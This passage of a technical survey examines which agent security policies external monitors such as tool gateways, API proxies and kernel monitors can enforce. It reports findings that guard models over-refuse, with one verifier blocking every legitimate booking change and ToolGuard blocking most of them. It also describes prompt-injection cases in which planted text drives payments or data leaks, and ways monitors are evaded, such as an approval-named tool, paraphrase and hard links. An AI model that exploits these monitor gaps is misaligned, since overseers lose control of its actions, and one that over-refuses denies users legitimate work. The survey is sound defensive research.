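Access to the prompt still doesn't establish who wrote each part. Model APIs label each message with a role, typically system, user, assistant or tool. The harness assigns these labels, which describe how text entered the conversation. A message labelled "user" may contain a letter the user pasted in or a file the harness attached. A tool result may contain an email thread with passages from several people, including the user. After compaction, a single model-written summary can combine all of these sources.

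Searching the earlier text for a value doesn't establish where the model got it either. The printer's account number may appear in the invoice, the letter and last month's bank statement, and the reply doesn't show which one the model used.

The proxy also cannot directly see what happens on the machine between two model calls. It receives the harness's report of a result. For the tampered skill, that would be the output of a script that ran without errors. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025), a survey of MCP security, makes a similar point about safety filters on models, which cannot see what a tool does afterwards.

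A company could run this proxy alongside a tool gateway and combine their records, but it would have to work out which model reply led to which tool call. MCP requires a request's identifier to differ from those of the sender's other pending requests, but it doesn't require the harness to reuse the identifier from the model's reply. Without a shared identifier, the company would have to match them by tool name, arguments and time, much as AgentSight does.

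### Context available at each position

In the table below, "visible" means the item passes through the position in readable form. "Inferable" means software could work the item out from evidence that reaches the position, with some risk of error. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, and its lineage is the chain of agents that led to it.

| Position | Dialogue | User's task | Approvals | Origin of arguments | Sub-agent lineage |
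|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel monitor, system calls only | Absent | Absent | Absent | Inferable from files opened earlier | Inferable if sub-agents are separate processes |
| Kernel monitor with probes on model traffic | Visible | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable |
| Egress proxy without decryption | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Egress proxy with decryption | Visible | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable |
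| Tool gateway | Absent | Absent | Visible if a server asked through MCP, otherwise absent | Inferable if the source came through the gateway | Inferable if the harness sends trace identifiers |
| Model-API proxy | Visible | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable |

A mediator that sees the dialogue can still only infer the user's task, because someone or something has to decide which words are the user's and what the user is asking for. It can also infer approvals that the user types into the chat, but a button click is visible only if the harness writes it into the conversation.

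Suppose the documents in the payment example are files on the user's computer, the harness reads them with a built-in tool, and the payment request goes to a remote MCP server. An egress proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic logs a connection to the same server in all three cases. The tool gateway receives three identical requests and has no earlier results to compare them with. If the documents had come through the gateway, it could take an account number that appeared in none of them as a sign that the user had typed it, but it still couldn't tell that the user had asked for the invoice payment and not for the one in the letter.

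A kernel monitor that records only system calls would log no opened document when the user typed the account number, an opened invoice in the second case, and several opened files, including the letter, in the third. The log distinguishes the first case only because the agent happened not to open a document. If the user had first asked the agent to read out the invoice and then typed the number, the log would look like the one in the second case.

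The model-API proxy receives the sentence "pay the printer's invoice" in one conversation and a request for a spending summary in another. A person could read the two and tell them apart at once, and a second model probably could too. The letter's demand for payment would normally be in a tool result, which is a useful clue. But if the user had pasted the letter into the chat and asked for a summary, the demand would be in a message labelled "user", along with the user's own words.

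## Which policies can an external mediator not enforce?

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls, security kernels and reference monitors all fit this description. A rule has to meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run by itself. It has no access to the other runs that might have happened.
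- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. A monitor can't let a bad step through in the hope of a repair, because the program might stop first.
- Every violation happens after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there is never a moment at which to intervene.

Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, which roughly means that a particular bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", switches when the program reads a file, and from then on refuses every send.

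"Every customer who pays receives the service" is not a safety property, because at any moment the service might still arrive. A ban on leaking a secret is not one either, because whether a message reveals the secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run.

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. A monitor can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a printer, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, also corrected problems in the original account of what monitors can enforce.

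*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) restates the result for a gate that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls. The gate can stop every violation without blocking any compliant call only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute, from its records and inputs, whether the next call would break it. Ray's counterexample is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows the payment, it can't reverse it when no confirmation comes, but if it blocks the payment, it also blocks users who would have confirmed. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would avoid the problem.

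Ray also discusses an email assistant that must send nothing further once the user has revoked its access. This is a safety property, and the gate needs to store only whether access has been revoked. But if the user revokes access by typing "stop emailing people" into the chat, a tool gateway receives no event and can't enforce the rule. Schneider's conditions are necessary, but they apply to the events that reach the monitor, and a policy about agents often depends on events it never receives.

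### Histories that look the same

A session's history is everything that has happened in it, and the mediator's view is the part of that history that reached the mediator. A mediator can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy never requires different decisions on the same call for two histories with the same view.

As with the three payments, the mediator must give the same answer for both histories in such a pair, so it gets one wrong. If no such pair exists, every combination of view and call has a single right answer, and the mediator could in principle look it up in a table. In practice, the table might be enormous, or the answer might depend on the meaning of text that no program interprets reliably.

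*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) provides the formal basis for this test. It classifies policies by the information a monitor keeps, from monitors with no memory, such as call-local guards, to monitors that keep every event in order. A monitor in between might keep the set of past events but not their order, which is enough to stop a consultant who has opened one bank's files from opening a competitor's.

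A monitor that records only the set of past actions cannot enforce a policy that permits only the sequences *a, b, c, d* and *b, a, d, c*. After *a* and *b*, the set is the same in either order, but the policy allows only *c* next if *a* came first and only *d* if *b* came first. Fong proved that a monitor that can distinguish more histories can enforce more policies. The monitor in Fong's model discards information it once had, while a gateway never receives the dialogue, but neither can enforce a policy that requires different decisions for histories it cannot tell apart.

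Extra information helps a monitor enforce a policy only if it distinguishes histories the policy allows from those it forbids. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who approves an email reply. The monitor records that she has approved one use of the "send" tool. Before the agent sends the reply, the model follows an instruction hidden in an email and sends her private data. The monitor allows this because the approval is unused, then blocks Alice's reply because the approval has been used. If the approval instead covered the exact text of the reply, the monitor would block any injected message that differed from it.

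What a monitor has to remember also depends on what each event contains. Fong points out that if every event carried its position in the sequence, a monitor that kept only the set of events could enforce as much as one that kept their order. Similarly, if a payment request carried a trustworthy record of the user's approval, a gateway could enforce an approval rule without remembering earlier events.

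A mediator that fails the test can still enforce a stricter policy. Schneider notes that a stricter policy also prevents every violation of the original, but may forbid harmless runs too, or in the extreme case all runs. Dongol studied a less drastic example, a monitor that permanently revokes certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. Dongol's computer-checked proof shows that this keeps injected instructions from leaking anything that the agent's plan wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof covers agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything untrusted, and it assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single call.

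A stateful gateway could apply this rule to the three payments if the documents came through it. It would revoke the payment tool as soon as the agent opened any of them, which would block the payment that the letter demanded but also the payment of the printer's invoice. Dongol's definition of security doesn't count the unpaid invoice as a failure. Even a monitor that denied every call would satisfy the definition, so Dongol advises checking separately whether the agent can still complete its tasks.

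### How much error the missing history causes

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) calculates the error of a call-local guard. Suppose the guard gives each call a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to comply with the policy. Its error is the squared difference between that score and the actual outcome, which is 1 if the call complies and 0 if it violates the policy.

Let *p* be the probability that a call complies, given the call and its full history. The lowest average error that any call-local guard can achieve is:

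```
E[p(1 − p)]  +  E[Var(p | call)]
```

The term `E[p(1 − p)]` is the error that remains even with the full history, for example because a customer's "sounds good" might or might not count as consent. The term `E[Var(p | call)]` is the added error from leaving the history out. It measures how much *p* varies among histories that lead to the same call. The guard has to give all of those histories the same score, and the best score is the average of *p* across them.

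Suppose an airline's agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before booking. Two sessions produce the same booking call, one with a confirmation (*p* = 1) and one without (*p* = 0). The full history shows whether the customer confirmed, so no error remains when it is available, and all of the error comes from the missing history. The figures below are calculated from the formula for two mixes of such sessions.

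| Confirmed / unconfirmed | Best score | Least squared error | Wrong decisions if the guard always allows | Wrong decisions if it always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 95% / 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 5% | 95% |

The guard achieves its low error of 0.0475 by giving every booking the same high score. If it must either allow or block each booking, its most accurate policy is to allow them all, which catches none of the unconfirmed ones.

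If the guard refused calls at random, it would refuse the same share of confirmed and unconfirmed bookings. Out of 1,000 bookings in the 95/5 mix, catching 45 of the 50 unconfirmed ones would mean refusing 855 of the 950 confirmed ones. Ray proves more generally that, for given information and a fixed mix of cases, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. No rule, combination of rules or cleverer model can do better with the same information.

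Both calculations assume a fixed mix of cases. An attacker who discovers that the guard allows every booking could make unconfirmed bookings much more common. Refusals can also change the mix, since an agent may respond by asking the customer to confirm. But the call-local guard would then receive the same call again, with no sign that the customer had confirmed.

### How often a real policy depends on the dialogue

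Kang and colleagues also counted how many rules in a typical company policy have this problem. They used the airline policy from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. They split the 167-line document into 43 requirements and labelled each by hand. A check could verify 14 from the call's arguments. The other 29, or 67 percent, depended on the dialogue, the result of an earlier lookup, or both.

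For an external mediator, the difference between dialogue and lookups is important, because lookups can pass through a gateway. Recounting the labels that Kang and colleagues published gives this breakdown:

| Part of the policy | Arguments only | Earlier tool results | Dialogue | Dialogue and tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Booking | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Changing a flight | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
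| Cancelling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Refunds and compensation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 15 | 4 |

A stateful gateway could in principle enforce the 10 requirements that need only earlier tool results. For example, customers can't change the flights on a basic economy reservation, and every payment method must already be in the customer's profile. The gateway can check these rules if the agent has already looked up the reservation or profile through it. Otherwise, it can refuse the change until the agent does the lookup. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents against formal specifications, has a similar rule that every cancellation must follow a lookup of the same reservation. A gateway with access to the airline's database could also look up the facts itself.

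Checking the remaining 19 requirements, or 44 percent, requires the dialogue. The broadest requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Because this rule applies to every change, a gateway without the dialogue can't fully verify any booking, even if it can check all the other requirements.

Some of the labels are debatable. Kang and colleagues identify three requirements that could reasonably be labelled "arguments only" instead. Two of them currently count as needing dialogue, so relabelling them would reduce that count from 19 to 17. Other labels seem to overstate what argument checks can enforce. For example, the policy forbids compensation for any reason it doesn't list. Kang and colleagues label this requirement "arguments only", although the reason for a payout comes from the conversation. Relabelling it would raise the count from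 19 to 20.

A few of the 19 aren't about tool calls. The agent must not make subjective recommendations or offer compensation that the customer hasn't asked for. It can break either rule by writing a sentence in the chat. A tool gateway couldn't prevent this even if it had a complete transcript, because there is no call for it to refuse.

### What happens when a verifier loses the dialogue

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard checks each call that would change a booking or issue a compensation certificate. It sits between the agent and the tools, but the benchmark's software also gives it the conversation. A second language model, the verifier, receives the pending call, the policy and the history. It checks the requirements and either passes the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. In the main version, the verifier also receives a checklist for each tool, which another model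 generated from the policy.

Kang and colleagues measured the value of the dialogue by removing it from a version of the verifier that had no checklist. The verifier still had the policy and all the tool calls and results, but not the messages between the customer and agent. This is close to the information available to a stateful gateway that handles all of an agent's tools. The agent and verifier were both GPT 5.4, and each task ran four times.

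On the 26 tasks that required the agent to make a change, the success rate fell from 26 percent to zero, and the verifier allowed no changes in 104 runs. On the 24 tasks where refusing was correct, the success rate was 95.8 percent with the dialogue and 99 percent without it.

The verifier moved to one end of the trade-off and refused, because the policy requires an explicit "yes" before every change and the remaining record did not contain one. If it had been instructed to presume that the customer had agreed, it would probably have leaned towards allowing too much. The zero therefore reflects this policy and these instructions, and other gateways might be too permissive.

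A success rate of 26 percent is also low, so having the dialogue didn't make the verifier accurate. With the checklist, success on the same tasks rose to 44 percent.

### Comparison with ToolGuard

Kang and colleagues also compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into Python checks. These checks receive a call's arguments but not the conversation. The results below are for the airline tasks and count a task as successful only if the agent completed it correctly in all four runs.

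| Agent's model | All 50 tasks: no guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | 26 tasks requiring a change: no guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 50% | 19% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 23% | 12% | 23% |

ToolGuard improved refusals with all three models, but it often blocked legitimate work too. It blocked between 71 and 79 percent of attempted changes, compared with 37 to 58 percent for PolicyGuard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already refused correctly in almost every case, so ToolGuard could add few correct refusals but could still block a lot of legitimate work.

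When Kang and colleagues pooled the three models, PolicyGuard performed better than both ToolGuard and no guard, and both differences were statistically significant. Its advantage over no guard came from better refusals. On the tasks requiring a change, it did about as well as no guard.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dialogue. PolicyGuard uses a language model and explains how to fix the problem, while ToolGuard uses fixed code and returns a standard error. ToolGuard's checks also look up customers and reservations rather than relying only on the arguments. Kang and colleagues estimate 7 to 10 lookups per run on tasks requiring a change. This makes ToolGuard closer to a gateway with access to the airline's database than to a purely call-local guard. The experiment that removed only the dialogue is better evidence because it changed nothing else.

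External checks don't always reduce an agent's usefulness. ToolGuard raised the overall score with GPT 5.4, and *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case where fixed checks on tool calls improved both safety and task success. The checks stopped the agent from making wrong changes it couldn't have recovered from.

Even with the full dialogue, PolicyGuard made mistakes. In one run, the agent said that a gift card had $200 left on it, enough to pay the extra $192 for a new flight. The verifier believed this and passed the call, but the booking system rejected the payment for lack of funds. In another, it blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of just "yes". The dialogue can also contain lies. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the share of tasks on which PolicyGuard's agent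 refused correctly in all four runs fell from 100 to 87.5 percent, which was still better than the 75 percent without a guard.

The audit, the dialogue experiment and the ToolGuard comparison all cover a single airline policy, and the experiments use 50 tasks with simulated customers. Kang and colleagues also tested PolicyGuard on the benchmark's retail and telecom tasks with GPT 5.4, but it added only about one percentage point in each. The airline improvement may therefore not be as large at other companies. The formal argument doesn't depend on these numbers, but one hand-labelled policy is weak evidence of how often companies' rules depend on dialogue.

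### Approval rules without any approvals

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in other kinds of work. It defines five general rules, each of which requires earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out. It then applies them to existing recordings of attacks from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark.

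The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 percent of the ordinary runs. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a rule such as "no payment without approval" flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of ordinary runs. Many of these tasks involve making a payment, and the rules could not distinguish payments the user wanted from payments the attacker wanted. The 29.3 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 123 recordings. Nobody reran the agents, so the figure shows how often a gate would have intervened, not how many tasks would have failed.

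Another set of recordings, STAC, consists entirely of attacks, each a chain of harmless-looking calls that ends in a harmful one. In one, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the entry. The monitor recognizes approvals by keywords, so it counts the `confirm_for_deletion` call as an approval, and the deletion rule misses the attack. A company could make some dialogue rules enforceable at a gateway by moving the approval into a tool, but only if the tool actually asks the user and the agent can't answer for them.

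### Policies by the least context they need

We can use the test to sort policies by how much information a mediator must receive to distinguish every pair of histories that require different decisions.

| Least context needed | Example | Mediator that could have it |
|---|---|---|
| The call alone | A reservation has at most five passengers. | Call-local guard |
| The call and a stored record | Customers can't change the flights on a basic economy reservation. | Gateway with access to the booking system |
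| Earlier calls and results | No payee receives more than a set amount per day. | Stateful gateway |
| The dialogue | The customer said "yes" to the full details before the agent booked. | Mediator that receives the conversation |
| The user's task | The agent pays only the bills that the user asked it to pay. | Mediator that receives the conversation and can interpret the request |
| The origin of a value | The account number comes from the invoice that the user named. | Mediator with a record of each value's sources |
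| Future events | A confirmation eventually follows every payment. | None that must decide at once |
| Other possible runs | No message reveals anything about the user's health records. | None, except by enforcing a stricter rule |

The table sorts policies by the information needed to enforce them, not by how hard they are to judge. Ray's rule against emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list requires no information beyond the call and the list. But wherever the mediator is, deciding whether a paragraph contains personal data still takes a judge that can make mistakes.

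Many policies also mix several kinds of context. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. A gateway with the reservation record can allow the cancellation if any of the first three conditions holds, and refuse it if none of them holds and the customer has no insurance. It needs the chat only when none of the three holds and the customer is insured, because the customer gives the reason there.

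## Can an external mediator tell which inputs shaped an argument?

A rule such as "the account number comes from the invoice that the user named" depends on provenance, the record of which sources supplied or influenced a value. Ordinary software can keep this record through information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and tracks them as a program runs. When a program adds two numbers, the tracking software gives the sum the labels of those two numbers only.

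A language model has no comparable steps for a mediator to follow. The user's request, the invoice and the letter enter the model as one stream of text, and any part of it may influence any part of the reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the only safe assumption at present is that each output carries every input's labels.

### How the labels pile up

Suppose the user who asked for a spending summary later asks the agent to pay the rent and types in the landlord's account number. The table shows the labels under the union rule.

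| Step | Labels on the model's next output |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a spending summary | user |
| The agent reads a bank statement | user, statement |
| The agent reads the printer's invoice | user, statement, invoice |
| The agent reads the printer's letter | user, statement, invoice, letter |
| The user types the landlord's account number and asks the agent to pay | user, statement, invoice, letter |

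The rent payment has the same labels as a payment demanded in the letter. A rule against payments that the letter may have influenced would block both, and would keep blocking payments for the rest of the session. If the agent saves its summary to a file, the file gets all four labels, and so does any later session that reads it. Soon every piece of data carries every label and the labels can't be used to tell data apart, a problem known as label explosion.

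Early in a session, a mediator can still use labels to tell the payments apart. In the three original histories, the payment to the typed account carries only the user's label, the invoice payment adds the invoice's label, and the payment in the spending summary case adds the letter's. But if the invoice also demanded a second payment to a different account, both payments would have the same labels, because the labels record what the model had read before it acted, not what the user had delegated.

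A stateful gateway can apply the union rule only to the results that pass through it. If a document reaches the model by another route, the rule is no longer safe, because the gateway may allow a call that the document influenced.

### Searching arguments for known values

A monitor can avoid the union by looking for particular values in each argument. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, built one for cases where an agent is allowed to read private data, such as a customer's profile, but not to send it to every service.

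In the first experiment, five models each prepared a product offer in 24 sessions, using invented profiles that listed an age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In most sessions, an untrusted memo asked for these details or claimed they were required. In 90 of the 120 sessions, the prompt also told the model to limit its use of the profile. The model still copied at least one protected value into the arguments in 40 of those 90.

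Their monitor checks a call after the model has written it and before the tool runs:

1. It looks up the tool's registered destination and permitted fields, and rejects unknown tools and fields.
2. It searches every argument for protected values, for planted markers, and for the outputs of registered transformations.
3. It checks whether the policy allows each match to go to that destination, in that field, for the current purpose.

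A registered transformation is a fixed rule for deriving one value from another, such as one that turns an income of $175,000 into the customer tier "premium". If the policy allows this transformation for financing but not for marketing, the monitor blocks a marketing call that contains "premium", even though the call doesn't include the income itself.

Dong and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying prepared calls, based on 12 of the sessions, against a local stand-in for the outside service. The monitor blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In a second set, about occupations, it blocked all nine prohibited calls and allowed all three authorized ones. These results show that the code follows its rules but, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, not how well it would handle calls that a model generates in normal use.

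The monitor can't recognize paraphrases or calculations that nobody registered. "A high earner in her forties" would pass undetected, although it reveals income and age. A match can also be a coincidence, since "premium" is a common word in product offers. A planted marker has no other source, so finding it is stronger evidence, but its absence proves little because the model may have used the record without copying the marker.

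The monitor also needs information that a tool gateway doesn't normally have. It takes the purpose from the active task, and it needs a list of protected values with their sources and permitted uses. A company could list the values in its customer database, but it would be harder to list an account number in a letter that nobody had seen before the agent opened it.

### ARM's graph of calls, results and refusals

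ARM, the MCP proxy described in *Causality Laundering*, tries to follow influence across several calls. Each call must pass four layers of checks, and any layer can refuse it:

- Fixed limits stop very long arguments, sensitive file paths, text that looks like a password or access key, more than 100 calls to one tool, and tools whose input format has changed since their first use.
- The provenance layer traces where the call's inputs came from.
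- Limits derived from a tool's input format restrict places where data could easily leak, such as allowing only 100 characters in a field called "note".
- The operator's own rules set out which tools the agent may use and with what values.

ARM's provenance layer keeps a graph of calls, refused calls, results and individual fields within results. It links each result to the later calls that used it. Each piece of data has one of five trust levels, which are, from lowest to highest, tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. A call gets the lowest trust level of any data upstream of it, and by default ARM refuses calls below trusted tool output. If an agent runs an untrusted email through a formatting tool and then sends the result, the graph still connects the sent result to the email.

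It is difficult for an external mediator to link a result to the next call because that link runs through the model. ARM's published algorithm takes as given the list of results that fed into a call. A proxy could fill in that list with every earlier result, which is the union rule again, or with only the results whose text reappears in the arguments, which would miss paraphrases.

A missed link is serious in ARM because a call with no data upstream gets the highest trust level. If the model rewrites an untrusted email in its own words and the proxy fails to connect the new text to the email, ARM treats the call as if it came from the operator's own instructions.

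Even a perfect record of where each value came from would leave out some influence. Suppose the printer's letter demands payment without giving an account number, and the model takes the number from the bank's trusted list of past payees. The record would show that the number came from a trusted source, but not that the letter caused the payment. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, and *Causality Laundering* says that fully tracking such flows is impractical because the model's reasoning is opaque.

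ARM tries to catch one kind of implicit flow. When a monitor refuses to let an agent read a protected file, the agent may learn from the refusal that the file exists and tell an outsider. The refused call returns no data, so ordinary tracking has nothing to label. ARM therefore links each refused call to the next call and refuses that one too. This link is a guess based on timing, so ARM can block a harmless call that comes next or miss a leak that comes several calls later.

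The evaluation used three hand-built scenarios: a leak after a refusal, untrusted text passed through a formatting tool, and an untrusted email address inside an otherwise trusted contact record. ARM blocked all three, each in under a millisecond. A simpler version, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none. But each scenario was designed around a feature that the simpler version lacks, and the evaluation didn't use a benchmark of ordinary work to measure how often ARM would block legitimate calls.

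### Running the model again without an input

One way to find out whether the letter caused the payment is to remove the letter, run the model again and see whether it still pays. *Causality Laundering* describes two defences, AgentSentry and CausalArmor, that test for influence roughly this way. Both need extra model calls while the agent is working, and both need the prompt, so a tool gateway cannot run them.

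An experiment by Dong and colleagues shows why the results are hard to interpret. They gave two models sets of profiles that differed only in income ($75,000, $175,000 or $275,000) and told the models not to use income. They ran each case five times. The calls differed in 58 of 60 pairs with different incomes, but also in all 120 pairs with the same income, mostly in wording. The 58 differences are therefore not strong evidence that income influenced the calls. The product tier, the field most likely to depend on income, was "standard" in all 60 calls.

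In a control test, the policy allowed income to determine the tier, and both models followed that rule in all 30 calls, so the method could detect influence on the tier field. Before even one payment, a monitor using this method would have to decide which fields to compare and then run each version several times.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this kind of test as one of three research directions. The others are labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input, and analysis of the model's internals. None of these yet gives a gateway a reliable replacement for the union.

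### Following files around the model

Data doesn't always pass through the model. When an agent runs a command that copies one file to another, the contents move between the files without entering the conversation, and a monitor on the machine can follow them. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, use this to label files while an agent works in a terminal:

1. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, while a local proxy holds any outgoing network requests.
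2. It records the system calls and translates them into simple actions, such as read, copy and upload.
3. It updates the labels. A copy takes the label of the original file. If the command prints a file's contents, the text enters the model's context, so Tether adds the file's label to a single label for the whole context. Anything the agent then writes from its context takes that label too.
4. It checks the actions against the policy. If they comply, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the requests, and otherwise it discards them.

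The single context label follows the union rule, but files that the agent copies without printing don't add to it. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second because the copy changed the file's label.

Tether can't detect which bytes a program copied. If a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats data as having flowed from the first to the second, even if the two are unrelated. This causes false alarms but avoids missing flows among the operations it traces.

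The policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, for example, that under their policy no permitted sequence of actions can send data labelled secret to an outside host. The proof starts from the list of simple actions, so it doesn't cover mistakes in translating system calls into those actions. When they had an agent attack Tether, they found that early versions of Tether missed hard links, which give one file a second name, much as Janus had missed `dup2`. In a small test of ten tasks, the attacks succeeded 40 percent of the time at first and never after two rounds of fixes.

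Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded sessions from two coding benchmarks to compare Tether with Auto Mode. Auto Mode is a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which a language model reviews actions before they run.

| Monitor | Attack sessions blocked (of 344) | Ordinary sessions wrongly stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
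| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect detection rate applies only to sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues left out sessions involving background processes or databases, though they say stricter rules could block those activities. They estimate that 28.2 percent of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other would require judging content, such as whether code written to a permitted file is malicious.

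The test wasn't fully independent either. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by running earlier drafts on benchmark sessions. They also used each task's description to set its protected files and permitted hosts, which gave Tether some information about the user's task in advance.

Of the 74 ordinary sessions that Tether stopped, 17 involved reading secret or sensitive files. A command that searches a whole disk for a word opens every file, including the secret ones, and Tether has to treat the agent as having learned their contents. Most of the other false alarms came from unrequested edits to protected files.

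### Tracking origin inside the harness

The harness can record more than an outside monitor because it handles every message. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which they previously called PCAS. Software built into the agent system reports each message, tool call and result to a separate monitor. The monitor arranges them in a graph of what may have influenced what, and checks each action against rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. The first two rules below come from their work, and the third adapts it to payments:

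```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Tainted(a).
```

The first line marks untrusted inputs as tainted, the second passes the taint to every event that depends on those inputs, and the third blocks tainted payments. An event depends on everything that the same agent did or received earlier, so for a single agent with one conversation this is the union rule. FORGE can be more precise when there are several agents, because a document that only one of them has read doesn't taint the others until that agent sends them something. Its graph also includes user messages and approvals, so a rule can require an approval that a gateway would never receive.

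FORGE doesn't require redesigning the agent, but its reports must be complete and correct, and someone has to mark the untrusted inputs. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about as rarely as with existing information-flow control, while agents completed substantially more tasks. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which describes another authorization system, cites an earlier result in which PCAS raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 percent across several models.

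FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, avoids much of the union by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. It could handle "pay the printer's invoice" like this:

1. The agent opens the invoice. FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to find the account number and amount. FIDES forces the answer into a fixed format and stores it in new variables.
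3. The main model requests a payment with those variables as the arguments.
4. FIDES checks the labels against its policy, replaces the variables with their values and sends the call.

The main model decided to pay without reading the invoice, so the invoice supplied the values but could not trigger an extra payment. The variables also show where the account number came from without a search for matching text, whereas a gateway receives only the number.

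The letter in the spending summary case would also stay in a variable. The model that read it could write a misleading summary but would have no payment tool.

CaMeL, another 2025 design, has the model write its plan as a program based on the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks each tool call. Untrusted documents can supply values but can't change the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the programs use a restricted form of Python in which features such as exceptions still make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

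This approach doesn't fit tasks well when the agent must read data before it can choose which tools to call. For example, if a user says "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", the agent must first read the list. FIDES can query the second model for specific facts or let the main model read the list. If the main model reads it, the context takes on the list's label, which restricts later calls.

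With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16 percent more using o1, though both models are now old. With the policy checks turned off, hiding text in variables reduced task completion by 6.3 percent. Some attacks also got through without the checks, so the labels have to be enforced as well as tracked.

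*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which builds on FIDES, states that such designs trust the user, the main model and the tools. These designs defend against hostile data, but their guarantees do not cover a main model that misuses its tools without any injection.

CaMeL and FIDES are also weakened by their trust in tools. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) explains that both label a tool's reply mainly from the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call. The harness has no record of what happens inside the tool, just as a gateway has no record of what happens inside the model. A malicious tool can keep confidential data from one call and release it in a later one. In one test, CaMeL labelled a reply as public when it came from a tool that had stored data.

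Aun and colleagues run each call in fresh copies of the tool and give each copy only the data that its destination may receive. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs. Like FIDES, this approach avoids the difficulty of tracing mixed data by keeping the data separate.

### What an outside monitor can establish

The table below gives the best answer a monitor can reach from what passes through it. A conservative answer may flag harmless data as a risk, but it doesn't miss a real influence as long as the monitor receives everything it needs.

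| Question | Answer from outside | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Did this exact account number appear in an earlier tool result? | Exact | The result must have passed through the gateway. |
| Did the agent receive the letter before it requested the payment? | Exact | The gateway must handle every route by which the letter could arrive. |
| Could the letter have influenced the payment? | Conservative | The monitor must assume so once the agent has received the letter. |
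| Did a terminal command move data from a secret file to another file or host? | Conservative | The monitor must trace every process and channel involved. |
| Did a refused call influence a later one? | Conservative only if the monitor suspects every later call | ARM checks only the next call, so it can miss an influence as well as suspect one wrongly. |
| Does a paraphrase reveal a protected record? | None from matching values | The monitor can only treat everything written after the agent read the record as protected. |
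| Which of two documents with the same account number did the model use? | None | The request contains the number but not its source. |
| Did the model pay because of the user's request or because of the letter? | None | Both were in the model's context, and the call is the same either way. |

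## Can the user's request be passed to an external mediator safely?

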